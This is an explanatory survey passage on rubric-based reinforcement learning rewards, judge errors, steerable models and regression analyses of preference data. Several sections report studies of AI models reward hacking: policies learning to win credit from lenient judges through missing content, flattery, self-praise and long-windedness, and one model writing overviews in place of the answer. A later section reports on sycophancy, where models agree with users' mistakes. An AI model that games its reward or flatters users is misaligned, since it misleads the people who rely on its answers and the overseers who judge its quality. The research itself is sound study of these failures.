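Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, adapt a model from educational testing that distinguishes between such responses. They call the method Rubric Response Theory. It treats each verdict as evidence of a single underlying quality z:

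P(criterion k met) = Φ(a(k) × (z − b(k)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, like σ in the Bradley–Terry formula. The difficulty b(k) is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination a(k) sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A network predicts b(k) and a(k) from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the researchers update it with new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts and a prior assumption that qualities are normally distributed around zero.

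If the three difficulties are −1, 0 and 1, each discrimination is 1 and the prior variance is 1, a response that fails only the hardest criterion gets 0.34, while one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25. Good responses rarely fail easy criteria, so failing one is stronger evidence of low quality.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Averaged over four datasets, the policy met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with the weighted sum. On hard and very hard criteria in two of the datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The model can also select the most informative criteria to judge. A policy trained with half the usual number of verdicts scored within 0.1 points of the weighted-sum policy trained with all of them. These gains are modest and come from one training run per condition. The measure also counts every criterion equally, whereas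 the weighted-sum policy learned to maximise weighted points.

The method makes the reward harder to interpret. A criterion's influence depends on how well its verdict predicts overall quality rather than on a weight the developer chose, so a requirement the developer considers vital could have little effect.

The assumption that the criteria all measure a single quality is also questionable, because a more complete response may be less concise. Yazdani and colleagues tested how well the verdict on one criterion could be predicted from the verdicts on the same response's other criteria. A response that met the criterion received a higher prediction than one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The verdicts are related, but not closely enough to treat them as repeated measurements of one quality.

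### Credit for missing content

In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

To measure how often judges do this, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. One copy left out everything needed to meet the criterion, and the other left out only generic statements. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

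| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the verdicts depended on the required content, the figures in the middle column would be close to zero. The exact numbers depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 deleted the content, but incomplete deletions would have to be very common to explain figures this high.

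Such errors can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose four responses get rewards of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. GRPO makes the second response more likely because its reward is above the average of 0.55. If 0.2 of that reward was for content the response lacks, its correct reward is 0.4 and the correct average is 0.5, so training should have made it less likely.

The policy can also learn to produce responses that cause these errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and science questions and every 25 steps examined the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of this new credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and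 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a compound requirement, treated an unstated claim as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other exploits, including flattery, self-praise and long-windedness. It introduces a testbed in which researchers give the judge a bias, so they know in advance what the policy could exploit.

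A smaller judge can be more accurate than a larger one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict GPT-4o's verdicts. Training with this judge raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. Outsiders can rerun a small open judge to check the rewards, which is harder with a commercial model that may change. But the classifier gives only a probability, without a written explanation.

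To fix this, Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the response meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the response's credit for that criterion. If the stent response got 0.9, 0 and 0.5, it would earn no credit. During training, they also reword unclear criteria, give more weight to common errors, and reward responses that a small model can use to answer factual questions.

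The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test about medical abstracts, by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models compared with GRPO and a fixed judge. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, came within 0.4 to 1.8 points of the full method. Much of the gain may therefore come from something other than how the judge assigns credit. On HealthBench-Hard, the full method beat GRPO by 2.46 points with Qwen3-4B, and removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22 points.

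### Rewarding coverage without precision

Even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had three strong models compare the original model with a medical policy trained with the more accurate judge. They chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

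The researchers then sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content had 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

Earlier experiments had shown signs of the same problem. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that a fixed template no longer works reliably. When Motwani and colleagues dropped criteria at random, the win rate over the original model rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one story benchmark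 but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, describe the usual rubric reward as *recall*, the share of desired content that a response covers. They add *precision*, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine the two:

reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the F1 score, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. The method decides which sentences are necessary by giving each criterion one unit of credit and dividing that credit among the sentences that address the criterion. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets 0.25 for it, which may be below the threshold the judge sets.

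Suppose a ten-sentence response has a recall of 0.9, but only three of its sentences are necessary and correct, so its F1 score is 0.45. A four-sentence response with three such sentences and a recall of 0.7 has an F1 score of 0.72. Rewarding recall alone would favour the longer response.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator.

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the original model | Average length |
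|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | n/a | 2,432 |
| Recall | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Recall, with criteria added during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Recall, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F1 score | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Training on recall made responses almost four times as long, and the evaluator nearly always judged them worse overall. The F1 reward kept about three-quarters of the gain in recall and raised precision above its original level. With β = 1.25, recall was 35.8, as high as with the recall reward, and precision was 49.0. The remedy preserved recall less well on ResearchQA, an outside set of research questions, scoring 58.9 against 64.4 for the standard reward.

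For the "overall preference" row, the judge decided only whether a response was better than the original model's, after being told to consider coverage, necessity and correctness. The resulting policy won almost as often as the F1 policy. With a different evaluation prompt, the F1 policy was ahead on these questions by 84.8% to 80.8%, but slightly behind on HealthBench, by 88.6% to 89.4%. Separate scores for recall and precision clearly improved both properties but had little effect on the overall verdict. Wu and colleagues found much the same with human labels, but in this experiment a language model gave every verdict, so people might see a larger or smaller difference.

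### What a rubric explains about the policy

A rubric makes the training target easier to inspect. Mahmoud and colleagues found the shortage of penalties just by sorting the written criteria. An outsider with access to the rubrics could have raised the same objection before training began.

The rubric is a less reliable guide to the trained policy, since parts of it may not affect the result as a reader would expect. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with and without pitfall criteria both scored 37.2 on HealthBench, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8. These scores give no sign that either part of the rubric helped, though an overall score may hide changes in particular behaviours.

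The same requirements can also produce very different policies depending on how they are scored. When Ryu and colleagues added necessity and correctness to the rubric as two general criteria, the evaluator preferred the resulting policy to the original model 4.3% of the time. When they had the judge check every sentence for necessity and correctness, and combined the result with recall in an F1 score, the evaluator preferred the resulting policy 44.0% of the time. To predict which policy would ramble, one would need to know the scoring formula and the unit of text being judged, as well as the criteria.

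If a rubric changes during training, a developer who publishes only the final version can leave out most of what produced the improvement. Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B using only the final rubric from their method. The model's HealthBench-Hard score rose from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 under the full method, so the final rubric recovered 5% of the gain. On a test with dental X-rays, it recovered 20.7%.

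Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much a policy's responses changed when the rubric was in its prompt. They sampled responses with the rubric present and calculated how likely the policy was to write the same text without it. The difference should shrink as the policy learns to follow the rubric. With the more accurate judge, it kept shrinking until the end of training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped shrinking or began to grow again partway through, even though the rewards GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising.

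## Steering tests: adjusting a model one property at a time

In the rubric experiments, developers fixed the criteria and their weights before training, so changing the balance would have required another training run. Wu and colleagues likewise retrained their policy for each of three weights on relevance. Property labels can also make a model adjustable after training, so that the same policy gives short answers to one user and long answers to another.

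### From labels to controls

SteerLM does this by putting property scores in the prompt. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, divide the training into four steps:

1. Train a model to predict property scores from a prompt and a response. The labels came from Open Assistant, a public dataset with human ratings of 13 properties. Dong and colleagues kept seven, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, and converted them to a scale from 0 to 9.
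2. Use this model to score other datasets, such as HH-RLHF, which has only overall preferences.
3. Train the policy to reproduce each response when given the prompt and the response's scores.
4. Sample new responses from the policy with a requested quality of 9, score them with the prediction model, and train the policy on them with the scores they actually received.

The loss in the third step is the ordinary one for predicting text, with the scores as extra input:

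loss = −Σ log π(next token | scores, prompt, text so far)

The policy can therefore learn from bad responses as well as good ones, because the scores mark them as bad. On 80 test questions judged by GPT-4, adding the scores raised the policy's total from 79.7% to 96.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total. Predicted scores also worked better than the human ratings they were based on. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the prediction model smoothing out noise and differences in strictness between annotators.

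Nothing in this loss checks whether a new response has the requested scores. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this in SteerLM 2.0, which samples several responses to each request and trains the policy towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule:

P(response | scores, prompt) ∝ P(scores | prompt, response) × P(response | prompt)

A response becomes more likely if the prediction model considers the requested scores a probable description of it.

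Another kind of control lets the user say how much each property matters, instead of what score it should have. The developer trains one reward model per property, then trains the policy with varying sets of weights. The policy receives the weights as input, and its reward is the weighted sum of the reward models' scores. *Conditioned Language Policy* presents a general framework for training a single policy that can trade off conflicting objectives, such as creativity and safety, at run time.

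Weights and target scores give users different choices. Suppose the policy could write any of three responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| C | 3.4 | 1.8 | 3.08 | 2.60 |

Changing the weights switches the best response from A to B. If the weights add up to 1, C beats B only when the weight on accuracy is above 0.75, and beats A only when it is below 0.57, so C never comes first. A user who wants C's compromise could request it by specifying its scores, but not by setting weights.

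A developer can also train a separate policy for each property from the same starting model and average their parameters:

θ = λ × θ(accuracy) + (1 − λ) × θ(brevity)

*Steerable Pluralism* mentions rewarded soups, a way to interpolate between rewards, for future work. This method trains a separate policy for each property and averages the policies' parameters, with λ setting the weights. Changing λ requires a new average but no new training, and adding a property requires training only one more policy. However, a network's responses don't change in proportion to its parameters, so averaging two policies with λ = 0.5 may not produce responses halfway between theirs.

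| Method | What needs labels | Fixed in training | Adjustable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Responses, rated on each property | The properties and their scales | The score requested for each property |
| Run-time weighting | Responses, rated or compared on each property | The reward models and the range of weights | The weight on each property |
| Policy merging | Responses, rated or compared on each property | One policy per property | The mix, including newly trained policies |

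### Asking for more or less of a property

People often find it easier to ask for "softer steps" than to choose a number. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022) built a control that accepts such requests for four simulated agents: a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a snake. It covered nine properties, such as step size, softness of movement and sharpness of steering.

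In the more successful of the two methods, the agent's builder first orders clips by each property. A Bradley–Terry model learns from these orderings to score how strongly a clip shows each property. Labels calculated from these scores then train a second model to give a clip a higher reward the closer its scores are to a set of targets. The user watches the agent and asks for more or less of a property, and the system adjusts the target by binary search. Three halvings are enough if success means landing in the right eighth of the range.

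Guan and colleagues compared the property method with learning a reward from the user's overall preferences between clips. They sampled 20 target behaviours per agent and counted how many times the user had to give feedback. The table gives ranges for two versions of the property method, one representing properties by number and the other by a description in words. The averages include only successful trials.

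| Agent | Property method, success | Property method, feedback | Preferences, success | Preferences, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 95–100% | 3.1–4.0 | 100% | 162.3 |
| Robot arm | 100% | 2.5–2.8 | 60% | 159.5 |
| Snake | 80–85% | 4.2–6.4 | 5% | n/a |
| Walking robot | 95–100% | 3.8 | 100% | 84.6 |

The user gives less than a tenth of the feedback that the preference method needs, but only after the builder has labelled about 200 clips. If each clip counts as one label, adjusting the walking robot by property takes more labels in total than the preference method for the first two requests, and fewer from the third onward. The savings grow as more people use the same properties.

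The test also favours named properties, because every target was a combination of the properties on the list. A user who disliked the robot's posture would have had no control for it, but could still have expressed a preference between clips. The system also sometimes couldn't change one listed property independently of the others. When the car was steering very gently, for example, the system couldn't increase the car's distance from the vehicle behind.

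### Tests that measure only the requested property

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM's toxicity control on 100 prompts that had previously drawn highly inappropriate responses from a model. As the requested toxicity rose from 0 to 3, 6 and 9, the average toxicity measured by the Perspective classifier rose from 0.063 to 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. These changes were in the requested direction but small for a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1.

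Some controls are much stronger than others. In *HelpSteer*, turning up verbosity increased the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters, while turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

None of these tests measured whether other properties changed too, but one of Dong and colleagues' examples suggests that they can. When asked for a joke with humour set to 6 or lower, SteerLM replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues present this as useful for a formal chatbot, but a user who wanted a drier tone would not have got a joke at all.

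Labels for one property can also affect other properties during training. *HelpSteer* reports that leaving out the verbosity ratings lowered the policy's score on a test of truthfulness from 0.561 to 0.522, while leaving out the correctness ratings lowered it only to 0.547. These differences come from single training runs, so they are weak evidence about any particular pair of properties, but they don't support the assumption that each label controls only the property it names.

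### Measuring side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured such changes directly. They asked language models to rewrite texts and tracked four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculated each property with a fixed formula, so a judge's halo effect couldn't influence the results. The difficulty formula uses syllables per word and words per sentence, and the formality formula uses the mix of parts of speech.

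Each text becomes a point with coordinates between 0 and 1. If z₀ is the original text, z* the requested result and ẑ the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance moved

Despite its name, a high orthogonality score is bad, because it means that much of the movement was a side effect.

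Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and a user asks the model to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, so the text moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.

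The main test had 2,048 requests, each to change three properties and keep the fourth the same. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the results at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so in a typical rewrite the unrequested changes were about as large as the requested ones. Larger models were better at changing a property by the right amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects barely improved with size.

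The requests deliberately included unusual combinations, such as more formal but shorter, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users run into side effects. Some miscalibration is unavoidable because the prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" rather than numbers.

### Why correlated properties move together

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, it also made them more formal. A text can score as harder on readability formulas without being more formal, but hard texts are usually formal, and a model that has learned from such texts may change both properties together.

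Suppose difficulty and formality have a correlation of 0.8 in the training text and both follow a normal distribution. Text that is one standard deviation harder than average will be 0.8 standard deviations more formal on average. A model that responds to "make this harder" by imitating typical hard text will therefore raise difficulty by 1 standard deviation and formality by 0.8, for an orthogonality of 0.8 / √(1² + 0.8²) = 0.62. With a correlation of 0.2, the orthogonality would be 0.20.

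The user could specify both properties, but the model may have few examples to learn from. Out of 1,000 texts that are one standard deviation harder than average:

- about 370 are at least one standard deviation more formal than average;
- about 90 have average formality or less;
- about 1 is at least one standard deviation less formal than average.

Llama 3.3 70B followed requests less accurately when they went against the usual pattern. Its steering error was 0.535 when it was told to change difficulty and formality in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when it was told to raise both or lower both.

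Property labels don't remove this problem, because they describe the training responses without adding the missing combinations of properties. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943. If the ratings were normally distributed, only about 2 in 1,000 responses one standard deviation above average in correctness would have average or lower helpfulness. A policy trained on the ratings would learn little about how to write such responses.

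Researchers have tried to separate correlated properties inside the model. In *activation steering*, they find a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a property and add it while the model writes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) warns that adding the directions for two correlated traits can overshoot, so its method first removes the overlap between them. For the traits "power" and "coordination", which had a correlation of 0.870, this reduced a measure of unwanted sensitivity from 1.492 to 1.112. Simply adding the two directions, without the paper's method for setting the level of each trait, gave 2.166.

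Removing the overlap also weakens the intended effect. Suppose two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.8, and each trait changes in proportion to movement along its direction. Subtracting 0.8 of the second direction from the first eliminates the effect on the second trait, but leaves only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the effect on the first. The developer then has to scale up the adjusted direction almost three times to get the same change in the first trait.

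### Prompting, resampling and reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce steering errors. More specific instructions, without a warning to the model to leave everything else alone, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts also reduced side effects, but the side effects remained large.

*Best-of-N sampling* generates N rewrites and keeps the one with the smallest steering error. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 the much stronger GPT-4.1 reached in one attempt. Small models can therefore write responses with lower steering error, but rarely do so on the first attempt. Each further doubling of N reduced the median error by at most 0.031. The method works only if someone can measure every property that matters in every attempt.

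Chang and colleagues then trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. They simplified the task to two properties, difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one of them. The table shows averages on new texts, and these averages aren't comparable with the medians from the four-property test.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
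|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error reduced that error by 60%, but the share of movement that was a side effect didn't fall. The original model could easily avoid side effects by changing very little. It returned 13% of the texts unaltered, which the trained model no longer did.

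Training on miscalibration alone more than doubled orthogonality, a measure of side effects, from 0.147 to 0.366. A developer who labels only the property that users want to adjust may therefore make side effects worse. The reward also has to include the properties that should stay the same.

Chang and colleagues also report that training almost eliminated the difference in side effects between requests that follow the usual correlation and requests that go against it. This happened mainly because the easier requests got worse, with average orthogonality rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For the harder requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

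### Can plain instructions do the same job?

A model trained on overall preferences might not need special controls. If a prompt asks for a brief answer, annotators will usually prefer the brief response, so overall labels can teach a policy to follow requests about properties such as length without separate labels for them. Instructions also aren't limited to a fixed list of properties. A user can ask for an explanation that would reassure a nervous first-time cook, which would be hard to express as scores for complexity and verbosity.

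Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested how precisely instructions work. They asked three models to write at five levels of a property, had GPT-4.1 rank the results, and calculated the correlation between the requested and judged order. They then repeated the test with a randomly chosen level of a second property in each prompt. For humour in stories, the results were:

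| Model | Humour only | Humour with a random level of persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Qwen3 lost little control over humour, so interference isn't inevitable even in a model of this size. Clarity was harder to control. When Gemma turned structured data into text, the correlation for clarity was 0.15 when it was the only property requested and −0.19 when a random level of politeness was requested too. These correlations measure only whether the levels come out in the right order, so a model could score 1.00 while making every response too funny.

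*GenCtrl* (2026) found errors of that kind. It asked small models for a story with a given formality score, then told them their score and let them try again. Even with this feedback, the models often overshot the target by a wide margin. Larger models were better calibrated, which supports the case for plain instructions, but Chang and colleagues found that size helped much less with side effects. All the models in these tests are well behind the strongest now available.

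*Steerable Pluralism* compares instructions with explicit property scores. The task is to choose which of two existing HelpSteer2 responses better matches a target, such as high correctness and low verbosity. One method describes the target in the prompt and lets a language model choose. The other, *few-shot comparative regression*, gives the model definitions and five scored examples, has it score both responses on each property, and picks the response whose scores are closest to the target. Random choice would be right about half the time.

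| Model | Target described in the prompt | Each property scored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Scoring's advantage grew from 7 to 11 points with the larger model. The scored examples alone don't explain this, since adding examples of correct choices to the prompt method didn't consistently help smaller models. Describing the target worked especially badly when the target called for low scores, because the models tended to choose the better response anyway. But the benchmark defines the correct choice by distance from the target, and the scoring method applies the same rule. The result is therefore good evidence that separate scores help a model match a numerical profile, but it gives little evidence about whether they help it write a response that fits one.

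Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest comparison for writing in *Steerable by Design*. They fine-tuned two versions of the same 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations that expressed particular concepts. One version received the concept as a written instruction, and the other received a SteerLM-style list of features with levels. The version with instructions expressed the requested concepts more strongly.

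This supports using instructions, but not decisively. Castillo and colleagues note that the comparison gives the version with instructions an advantage. An algorithm had also found the list's 844 features in text, so they could only approximate concepts that an instruction could name directly. Human ratings of a few familiar properties might have worked better. A language-model judge scored how well the responses expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, but not whether other properties, such as formality or length, also changed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes broader checks that also cover general abilities, safety and reliability.

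Users can have sliders for properties that nobody labelled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a system that turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny" or "in 3 paragraphs", into sliders and other controls. Moving a slider changes the probabilities of the next words as the model writes, without further training. The system also highlights which parts of the response each control influenced. In a study with 12 participants, people matched target preferences more precisely with these controls than with prompts alone, and found the system more transparent. A better interface may therefore provide some of the precision that people expect from property labels, even if the model was never trained on them.

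## Explaining preference data with properties stated in words

Researchers can study properties that nobody labelled, even in datasets that contain only overall preferences. The usual method starts with a written list of properties. A language model scores both responses in each pair on every property, and a regression finds the weights that best predict which response people chose:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ w(k) × [s(k, A) − s(k, B)])

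Here s(k, A) is response A's score on property k, and w(k) is the weight, or coefficient, of that property. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of property scores in place of a neural network's single score.

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of the method. It had a language model rate responses from 1 to 10 on 13 properties, added response length as a fourteenth, and rescaled the scores for each property to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On HH-RLHF, with GPT-3.5 giving the ratings, helpfulness had the largest coefficient, 0.246. Since σ(0.246) = 0.56, this means that if one response is a standard deviation more helpful than the other and they score the same on everything else, people choose the more helpful one 56% of the time. In practice, a more helpful response usually scores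 higher on other properties too, so people will choose it more often than that.

### Different scores, different explanations

Go and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from a smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL. The preferences and the property names stayed the same, but some coefficients changed a great deal. A high score is good on every property in the table.

| Property | Coefficient, GPT-3.5 ratings | Coefficient, Flan-T5 ratings |
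|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

A reader would conclude from the first column that annotators like readable responses, and from the second that they dislike them. Go and colleagues describe the order of the coefficients as generally consistent apart from a few features, but the rank correlation between the two lists across all 14 is only 0.27. One reason may be that the two models interpret "readable" differently. Another is that most of the properties are positively correlated, so the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. In the second column, for example, the coefficients for readability and ease of understanding almost cancel out.

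The overall scores were much more stable than the explanations. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data, used one model in each pair to pick the best of many responses, and had the other score its picks. The models built on named properties diverged less than conventional reward models did. Claude 2 also judged their picks to be better. It preferred the Flan-T5 version's picks to random responses 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a conventional reward model built on Flan-T5. But it preferred picks based on Flan-T5's helpfulness rating alone 70.7% of the time, so most of the improvement came from asking a language model for one overall rating.

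### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues used regression to investigate *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Claude 2 suggested properties, and the researchers merged similar ones into a list of 23. For each property, GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Each comparison counts as +1, 0 or −1, so response A in the pasta example might get +1 for truthfulness and −1 for friendliness.

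The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it hadn't seen, close to the roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single property changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive properties, although annotators also favoured truthful responses.

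These weights describe the labels, and a policy trained on those labels may behave differently from what the weights suggest. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The model did this less often when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed.

The list also omitted an important property, whether the user was right, even though GPT-4 judged which response agreed more with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the validity of users' claims and rate how far each response agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed more with the user minus how often it agreed less. Community Alignment is a dataset with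 annotators from five countries.

| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people preferred agreement much more strongly when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. This weakens the idea that its annotators simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena shows the reverse, since the strongest reported preference for agreement was in cases where the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset has many valid claims, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons and a model can still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

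Their comparison separates valid from invalid claims but doesn't hold length, detail or tone constant, which the regression by Sharma and colleagues partly did. An analysis could do both by adding validity and its interaction with agreement to that regression.

### Properties that matter in combination

A weighted sum without interaction terms assumes that each property has the same effect in every pair. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) avoided this assumption by predicting preferences with decision trees, which can learn how properties interact. They studied *rationales*, models' explanations of their answers, using 1,367 questions from the Chatbot Arena benchmark and 80 from MT-Bench. Three language models and the three lead researchers scored the rationales on 12 properties.

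Since decision trees don't have one coefficient per property, Li and colleagues used a method called SHAP. It takes the difference between the prediction for one pair and the average prediction, and divides it among the properties. To find a property's share, SHAP adds the properties in different orders and averages how much adding that property changes the prediction.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness were usually among the most influential properties, but their order depended on who gave the scores. On Chatbot Arena, plausibility ranked first when GPT-4o gave the scores, correctness when either of the other two models did, and completeness when the researchers did. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted against a rationale when GPT-4o gave the scores, but in its favour when either of the other models did. The decision trees can handle combinations of properties, but these differences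 show that they don't solve the problem that Go and colleagues ran into.

Simple averages can completely hide the effect of a property. Refusing to answer is usually right when a request is dangerous and wrong when it is harmless, so whether a response refuses could determine many choices even if refusals are equally common among chosen and rejected responses. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found refusal rates of about 72–73% for both chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Chosen responses were only about 16 characters longer on average, and the two groups were about equally similar in meaning to the prompt.

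Adding refusal, length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt to a text-based reward model raised its accuracy from 72% to 83%. Toxicity helped most when added alone, raising accuracy to 78%. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gain to interactions between the properties and the text, which their model includes. This is reasonable, but they did not test it by removing the interaction terms. Their refusal detector may also be picking up other things, since a refusal rate above 70% seems too high for this dataset. The text still contributes to every score, so the four properties explain only part of a preference.

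### Asking a language model for the principles

A fixed list limits what researchers can find, so others ask a language model to propose properties after reading the data. Developers sometimes give a language-model judge a written list of principles, called a *constitution*, and use its choices as training labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the choices to the principles. They look for the constitution of at most n principles that lets a judge reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. Their method has five steps:

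1. A language model reads each pair and its label, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records whether it favours the first response, the second or neither.
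5. The algorithm drops principles that rarely apply or that do more harm than good, ranks the others by correct minus incorrect choices, and keeps the top n.

If a principle applies to 40 of 100 pairs and gives the right answer in 28 of them, its net contribution is 28 − 12 = 16. A principle that applies to 12 pairs and gives the right answer in 11 has a net contribution of 11 − 1 = 10, so it ranks lower despite being more accurate.

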